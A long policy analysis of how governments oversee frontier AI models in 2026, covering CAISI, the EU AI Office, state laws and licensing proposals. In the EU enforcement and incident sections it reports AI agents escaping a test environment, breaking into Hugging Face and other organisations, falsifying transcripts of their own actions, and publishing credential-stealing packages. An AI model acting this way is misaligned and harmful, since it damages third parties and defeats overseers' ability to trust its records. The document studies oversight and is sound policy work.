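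By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and blocks dangerous ones. It said the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, the public gained little safety from 18 days of disruption and a more restrictive product. The officials who thought the jailbreak was serious would consider the stricter blocking a success.

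Anthropic also reported that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is the closest thing to evidence that CAISI deferred to Anthropic, but it is weak because the researchers did their own tests instead of accepting the company's. However, the public has only Anthropic's description of their conclusion, because CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments that month.

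The settlement may make CAISI more dependent on the firms it tests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, assign staff to work with government evaluators, and supply "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. CAISI has $15 million a year and could do much more with that computing power. Drug companies also pay for much of the FDA's reviewing, but under a statute that applies to all of them. Anthropic offered its help voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

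### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. The source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

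OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the model went to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

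CAISI had a clearer role this time. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it ran additional tests before the general release, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. CAISI could check the experts' answers against the model.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Bessent (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He did not say what the changes were, so it is impossible to tell whether CAISI found a problem that OpenAI fixed, or whether the tests changed nothing and the talks were about something else.

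### CAISI's part in the decisions

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it | Evidence known to the public | CAISI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, after discussions among senior officials | Existence of a report by Amazon researchers | Apparently tested the model days earlier |
| 26 June | Return of Mythos 5 to approved organisations | Lutnick | Unpublished review of diversion risks | Technical meetings with Anthropic |
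| 26 June | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | An unnamed source's description of its capability | Unclear |
| 30 June | End of export controls on both Anthropic models | Lutnick | Unpublished review of diversion risks; Anthropic's own results | Tested the safeguards, according to Anthropic |
| 9 July | General release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, after talks with Lutnick and Bessent | None beyond OpenAI's own results | Tested the model |

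CAISI did not block Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and there is no good evidence that it approved them without proper scrutiny. Officials largely bypassed it. They consulted it more on GPT-5.6, but outsiders cannot judge how much weight its advice carried.

A shortage of staff explains only part of this. CAISI had tested Anthropic's model and could have told the decision-makers something useful, but it lacked authority. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but according to Transformer it has more influence because it works closely with the country's cybersecurity agency and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Money may matter more for the quality of the testing. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for these models list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. That comparison could be unfair to CAISI,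 since some of its work is classified.

The SEC failed to verify an outsider's correct analysis of Madoff, while in June 2026 the government acted on an outsider's report within three days of Fable 5's launch. In both cases officials could have compared the claim with independent evidence. The obvious check in 2026 was to try the reported technique on older models, which CAISI's staff were well qualified to do. No official has said that anyone asked them to do this before the directive went out.

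### Licensing in practice

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the government now controls the release of frontier models through something like licensing. Conner accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that they turned every later request into an implicit threat. A president could secretly use this power to reward one company or punish another, and the administration was already in court over its attempt to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

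The libertarian Cato Institute opposes licensing in principle but considers the current arrangement "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". The FDA at least decides on technical grounds and under rules set by Congress, whereas in June, according to Cato, nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato also concludes that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Fable 5 is a poor example of that, since Anthropic had let the government test it before the launch. If anything, the case suggests that taking part does not protect developers.

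The administration denies that it licenses AI models. After Axios reported that GPT-5.6 had received a "green light", a White House official said, "No such permission is required or granted," and added that companies decide when to release their models. That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's announcement about Fable 5, in which he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

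For Anthropic's two models, "licensing" was close to literally true. From 12 June until Lutnick removed the requirement, Anthropic needed a licence to offer them to foreign users, and in practice to any users. GPT-5.6 is a less certain case, because OpenAI could legally have refused the request. Conner thinks OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the directive. It is not yet known what would happen to a developer that refused.

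Anthropic and its critics both want Congress to replace the informal arrangement with legislation. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Cato wants narrower rules than either.

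The administration finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but kept it secret, and it was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September. There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because publishing a test of cyberattack skills could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. Secrecy is harder to justify for deadlines, grounds for refusal and rights of appeal.

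According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), another weakness is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the paper, proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards. Because these centres take no money from the developers, they would avoid the conflict of interest that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat. Liu acknowledges that the extra step would take time and resources.

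### Secrecy and the move towards the White House

In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the two White House officials responsible for cyber and science policy to let it resume. In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he said that CAISI had exposed serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them.

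Publication also protects a testing body from its own superiors. If CAISI publishes a warning and officials still allow the release, they have to explain why. If it can only brief them privately, they can ignore the warning without consequence, and the developer can describe CAISI's findings favourably without being contradicted. Private briefings also leave no public record of what CAISI recommended, so researchers cannot study its leniency as Frakes and Wasserman studied that of patent examiners.

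The people CAISI briefs are also gaining more control over its staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department made the move necessary.

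ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, cites two former government officials who said that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

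The move could address CAISI's main weakness, since the events of June suggest that testers without access to senior officials have little effect on what those officials decide. But Kratsios' and Cairncross' offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. If those offices also supervise the testers, a CAISI researcher whose results contradict a decision will have to report them to the people who made it. FAA specialists who objected to Boeing's designs were in a similar position when their own managers sided with the company.

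CAISI also has no permanent director. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. Other staff have left too. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer prefers a competent tester to an unpredictable one.

In November the Associated Press still put CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. No statute defines CAISI's duties, so an administration can change or abolish them. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Supporters wanted more money, but House budget rules prevented it. A separate draft bill would put CAISI in charge of licensing private auditors. Neither bill had become law as of July. Charlie Bullock of the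 Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the first bill CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Developers and the Commerce Secretary could still disregard its results.

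## The European AI Office and the US state AI laws

Under the European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, a developer does not need approval before releasing a model. It writes documents about the model's risks, publishes them or sends them to an authority, and releases the model when it chooses. The authority can then ask questions, investigate and seek fines, but the model stays on the market if the authority does nothing. A shortage of staff is therefore likely to mean that nobody checks whether the documents are accurate. It cannot create a queue of products awaiting approval, the way it did for new chemicals at the EPA after 2016.

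The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that CAISI lacks. It can demand access to a model and, in serious cases, have the model withdrawn. CAISI has more testing experience, since no evaluation by the AI Office had become public by early December.

### Powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Developers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks", must also evaluate them, keep them secure, report serious incidents and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives cyberattacks and loss of control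 as examples of such harm.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Office can escalate a case. The Office starts by demanding documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of scientific advisers raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

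The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) can give evaluators access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers that host it. The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. In an emergency, it can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law.

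That emergency power is the closest the Act comes to refusing a licence, but the Office has to build a case before using it. The Office must also give a developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing an ordinary fine. American patent examiners, who must also document a reason to refuse an application, refused less often when they had less time. If the AI Office behaves the same way, a staff shortage would lead to fewer investigations.

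### Staff and recruitment

Several of the Office's six units promote AI instead of supervising it, so its total headcount overstates the number of staff who work on supervision. In spring 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit at 71 when enforcement was about to begin.

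The Office grew slowly. In February 2024 the Commission thought it would need about 100 people but had planned no extra money for them in the EU's 2021–2027 budget (Euronews, 2024). That May the Commission promised more than 140 staff from the day the Office opened, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). More than a year later, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* still put the number at just over 125.

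Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported that the AI Office planned to hire 53 more people because it was taking over enforcement that national authorities would otherwise have done. Some of the added staff will therefore do new work, such as supervising products that a developer builds on its own model.

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people. It is unclear how many have started. In a recruitment call, the European Commission (2026) estimated that about 40 contract posts would open in the Office during 2027, mainly in the safety and compliance units. If these are the posts McNeil reported, the Office began its first investigations without most of the new staff.

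Even with 40 more people, the two units would have about 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200. Pour Demain, which campaigns for full enforcement of the Act, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. An opinion article in European Business Review pointed out that the Commission had already promised 200 people for a comparable job, enforcing its rules for large online platforms.

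Pay is one obstacle to hiring at the AI Office. Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, which are lightly taxed, while technical staff at the leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The Commission hires only EU citizens and tries to balance nationalities, which further limits the pool of candidates. Britain's AI Security Institute, which can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs and pays more than usual civil service rates, employed around 250 people by August 2025. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved there that year.

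Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser, who helps with model testing, closed in December 2024, but Euronews (2025) reported the following May that the Commission had still not filled it. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, shortly before enforcement began in August 2026.

The Office has nevertheless attracted able people, including researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, mostly academics, whom the European Commission appointed to renewable two-year terms. The Commission may appoint panel members directly as evaluators. When it judges an evaluator's independence, it must consider any contract the evaluator had with an AI developer in at least the previous twelve months. This rule is a sensible protection against the conflict of interest that distorted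 pollution audits in Gujarat, but it may exclude some of the people who know the models best.

### A code that developers helped to draft

The AI Act leaves most of the detail to a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign and follow to demonstrate compliance. The AI Office draws up such codes "in cooperation with leading AI developers", scientists and other experts, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. The code was finished after its deadline of 2 May 2025. By mid-September, 27 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but Meta had declined.

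A developer that signs the safety chapter writes its own framework for managing systemic risks and reports the results of its own evaluations. It also decides who inside the company oversees those risks, who owns them and who provides assurance that the controls work. It must give these people adequate money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers developers a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities. The Office could easily use it to check whether a company has named somebody for each job, but it would need interviews and internal records to find out whether that person can stop a release.

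Critics see deference in this arrangement because the regulated firms helped to write the standard and supply most of the evidence that they meet it. The Commission has said that signatories can count on "increased trust" and that it will focus on whether they follow the code, while other developers should expect more requests for information. In November 2026, Pour Demain and two other groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Their letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results.

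The main defence of involving developers in the drafting is that they have the expertise. Their engineers know how they trained a model, which tests it failed and what changed between versions. Regulators who wrote detailed rules without them would probably set some tests that measured nothing useful and soon went out of date. Independent experts also took part in the drafting, and the Commission approved the result. The Commission can fine a developer for supplying inaccurate information, so a false declaration carries a risk.

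This is a good argument for letting developers write the documents, but someone else still needs to check them. The Minerals Management Service also relied on standards written by the oil industry, and the investigators complained that it had too few experts to judge them. Boeing's engineers had the expertise to question MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, but their concerns never reached the FAA. Whether the code amounts to deference depends on how often the Office tests what developers tell it.

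### Enforcement up to December 2026

Before August 2026 the Office supervised developers through informal discussions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls this approach "very cooperative". His firm represents developers in Europe, so he saw it from their side. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Office still says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve.

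The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Virkkunen did not name these developers. She said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. Outsiders cannot tell whether those developers had already answered the questions or whether the Office was easier on companies it knew well.

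Two accidents gave the Office its first hard cases. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies volunteered documents, but that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office therefore did not simply take the developers at their word.

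The later questions covered how many incidents had happened, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. No fine under the Act's rules for general-purpose models had become public by then.

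The AI Office's four months without issuing a fine are weak evidence of deference. The Commission's rules for the largest online platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph. The team handling those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had experience from competition cases, so the AI Office has not been noticeably slow.

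The Office may also be unsure whether the law covers what happened. The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the Commission drops the cases for lack of jurisdiction, more staff would not have helped. Political pressure may be another reason for caution, since earlier European fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump.

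How the Office closes these inquiries will be more informative than how long they take. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that roughly 700 of about 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that some agents successfully falsified the transcripts of their own actions. Even an honest account from OpenAI could therefore be wrong. The Office would be deferring to the company if it ended its inquiry after reading OpenAI's answers, without examining the underlying records or the models. The Commission may also accept binding commitments from a developer and close the case, which would save work at first but require someone to check later that the developer kept them.

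The Office may not be ready to do the most thorough kind of evaluation. On 27 November it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders work inside a developer for an extended period with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what qualifications these evaluators need, what they should be allowed to see and when a developer may withhold their findings. It is reasonable to consult people who have done this work, but these are basic questions for an office that already has the power to demand employee-level access.

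### Incidents the Office may never hear about

Because developers do not need permission, the Office depends on them to report what goes wrong. The Act requires them to report "serious incidents", but its definition of the term was written for finished AI products. It covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A cyberattack that causes no physical damage may not qualify. The Commission's guidelines and the code both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but LawAI points out that neither is binding.

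OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Office. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that the company never meant to release, and the Act applies mainly to models on the European market. LawAI thinks the duty to report came more clearly from the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public during the incident. If only the internal model had been involved, a developer could have argued that it had no duty to report.

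In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The law's unclear wording may explain these gaps, and LawAI recommends clarifying the definitions and rewarding companies that report voluntarily. More reviewers alone could not make up for missing reports. The Office has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. These channels could bring in information that a developer leaves out, if there are enough staff to follow it up.

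### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), an agency better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes. Developers send Cal OES quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries cover only the assessments a developer has chosen to make, so a company can limit what the state learns by doing fewer or less thorough assessments.

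Cal OES, the emergency office that reads the reports, can do little when one leaves out something important. LawAI notes that a report need only describe the incident briefly, date it, explain why the law covers it and state whether the developer was using the model internally. SB 53 does not authorise Cal OES to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The California Department of Justice has general powers to investigate, but Cal OES could not compel an answer under this law even with more staff.

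Many serious incidents would not reach the office. A developer must report a loss of control, or the theft of a frontier model's weights, only if it causes death or injury. A third category requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A fourth covers deception by a model, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk, which is hard for a developer to judge. An agent that escaped and attacked another company, as OpenAI's did, would often fall outside these categories.

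California's Executive Order N-9-26 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments to the law, including a broader definition of a critical safety incident. LawAI wants Cal OES to have the power to demand records and testimony, to order a developer to investigate specific questions, and to examine the systems involved with the help of outside experts. These changes would give technically trained staff useful work.

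New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced in December 2025 that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee the developers and publish yearly reports. The department has long supervised banks and insurers, so it is used to questioning large companies about risk, but it will have to hire or borrow people who understand frontier models.

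New York can fine a developer only up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The European maximum for the same company would be at least fifteen times as much. A developer that expects a small office to ask few questions has little financial reason to worry about the ones it does ask.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Until then Illinois, like California, will depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose.

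It is unclear how many people any of the three states will assign to this work. California's emergency office receives reports but has little power to question them, while New York has created a specialised office. Illinois will delegate much of the checking to private auditors, which could allow a small state staff to oversee more. But if developers choose and pay the auditors, the auditors will depend on them, as auditors in Gujarat depended on the factories they inspected, and Illinois would need its own technical staff to check the audits.

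## AI licensing proposals and what happens when the reviewer runs out of time

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and a group of US lawmakers each proposed outside checks of frontier models for catastrophic risks. Their plans differ most in what happens to a model if the reviewer is overloaded, cannot get proper access or disagrees with the developer. OpenAI would let the developer release the model if the government missed its deadline. Anthropic would let a government agency block models, but under one version of its plan the agency could not act on its own assessment of the danger. The lawmakers' FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors paid by the developers.

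### OpenAI's blueprint and the missed deadline

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes a federal law that would make CAISI a permanent agency with its own statute, more money and faster hiring. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, developers would have to let it evaluate their most capable models before public release. CAISI would test what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked, and could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings with its own response, then decide for itself whether to release the model.

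Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model "without penalty".

OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper. It also wants to protect "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a series of improved versions and learning from each. If every version had to wait for an evaluation of unknown length, developers might combine their changes into a few large releases, which would be harder to test. OpenAI acknowledges that new agencies are hard to build, and wants each new duty for CAISI to come with the staff and money to perform it.

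Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, critiques OpenAI's blueprint of the same title clause by clause. She objects that "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest", because an overloaded CAISI would lose even its chance to publish a warning before release. Developers would still have to disclose CAISI's findings and would remain liable for severe harm. Khan thinks that is enough for most purposes, but liability cannot undo a biological attack. She regards OpenAI's reluctance to put a government censor between a company and its customers as legitimate, though it removes the only means of blocking a release.

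Khan would either fund CAISI well enough to keep up or change what happens at the deadline, for example by granting a time-limited extension. An extension would help with a busy month but not with a permanent shortage of staff. Suppose, using invented figures, that CAISI can finish four evaluations a month and developers submit six models in the same month. Under OpenAI's rule, two models go on sale without a finished evaluation. With a one-month extension, CAISI can finish those two the following month and clear the backlog if no more than two new models arrive. If six models arrive every month, the backlog grows by two a month, and at the end of the fourth month two models reach the end of their extension unexamined.

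OpenAI's condition that CAISI must be ready first partly addresses Khan's objection. But an agency can later lose capacity, and CAISI lost two directors in 2026. A late evaluation would still have some value because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, though the developer cannot recover stolen or published weights.

The phrase "other constraints" is also broad enough to cover cases in which a developer hands over its model late or in a form CAISI cannot run. CAISI would need the power to restart the review period when an application is incomplete, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

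Money would solve only part of the problem. According to Khan, the House draft that the FRONTIER Act came from implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, seven to ten times its 2026 budget. She expects the harder limits to be a shortage of experts, whom AI companies can pay far more, and the cost of classified computing facilities. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did so before CAISI had working tests, neither set of rules would be in effect.

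### Anthropic's outside evaluators

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, chief executive Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed FAA-style regulation for them. Under this proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

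The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months.

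Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review, including its opinion on whether the company had redacted too much.

A government agency would read these documents and could act if it found one of four violations:

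- The developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

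Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to limit this power. Under the one it calls "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. Suppose the agency's scientists found that a model could help someone design a dangerous virus, but the evaluator had concluded that the risk was low. The agency could not use its scientists' finding as grounds to block the model. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access.

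This restriction would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, such as the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's own models two days later. It would also suit a small agency, because checking how an evaluator worked takes less expertise than testing a frontier model.

The drawback is that the developer hires the evaluator who makes the most important judgement, much as factories in Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors. Anthropic recognises the danger of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most generous evaluator. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, and that a common industry fund could pay them. An agency would need its own experts to produce useful ratings.

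Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to be able to do the evaluations itself. The limits on discretion would then matter much less, since a government evaluator's finding of significant risk would presumably count as the fourth violation.

An overloaded evaluator would not automatically clear a model under this framework, because too little review time is itself a violation, but somebody at the agency has to notice it. The framework does not clearly require an outside review before each release. The evaluator reviews the latest six-monthly risk report, so a new model could be in use for months before an outside review. Under another of Anthropic's options, the agency could impose penalties only by going to court, with temporary measures available for imminent catastrophes. An office with a few lawyers could bring only a few cases, and the other models would stay on the market.

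This is weaker than the FAA's authority, since no airline may fly a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified it. Amodei's essay discusses overload only in other fields. He predicts that AI will produce so many new drugs that it will "jam or overload" the FDA's approval system unless the agency reforms. Evaluators of AI models could face the same problem if developers release models faster than evaluators can hire staff to review them.

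### Amodei's November plan

By November Amodei wanted the government to intervene earlier in a model's development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier AI development.

Under the plan, as Parekh (2026) describes it in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, developers would have to assess a frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or third parties they licensed, would test models, and the government could stop training runs as well as releases. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions. He also prefers to base limits on a model's capabilities rather than on computing power, because developers could then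 earn permission to continue by improving their safeguards. Parekh, a technology writer who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, calls the combination "something close to a license to train".

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. After training a model that advanced the frontier, a developer would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. The newspaper attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure.

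Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic may extend. He also delayed the initial training of the company's next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers this delay very substantial, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days on its own could therefore lose most of its lead, whereas a law that made all of them wait would largely preserve their order. This is a good reason to require the waiting period by law instead of relying on companies to volunteer.

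A waiting period needs few staff because it applies whether or not a reviewer has finished. The government would only have to know when training ended and whether the developer's researchers had begun to use the model too early, which embedded evaluators could check. But the wait would end after 90 days even if testers were still working, and the government would then have to use its separate power to block the model or let the developer proceed.

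The rest of the plan would need far more people. Suppose each of five developers starts two training runs, begins using four models internally and releases four to the public each year. A body that reviewed only public releases would make 20 decisions a year. Under Amodei's plan it would make 50, including some about models that did not yet exist and so could not be tested.

The developers have more of the people needed than the government does. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 staff into alignment, security and safeguards work. That is over three times CAISI's entire staff. OpenAI's leaders also called for limits on AI capabilities that day, but according to Parekh they proposed no enforcement and no role for government.

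### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed auditors

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), the bill came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would create national standards for risk management, audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers.

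Private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) would carry out the audits. The government would license them, and the developers would pay them. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders.

The main argument for private auditors is that they can supply expertise the government lacks. The January 2026 proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an auditing system would avoid relying entirely on governments for technical skill, capacity and agility. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that a growing number of policymakers, industry leaders and advocates want independent assessments.

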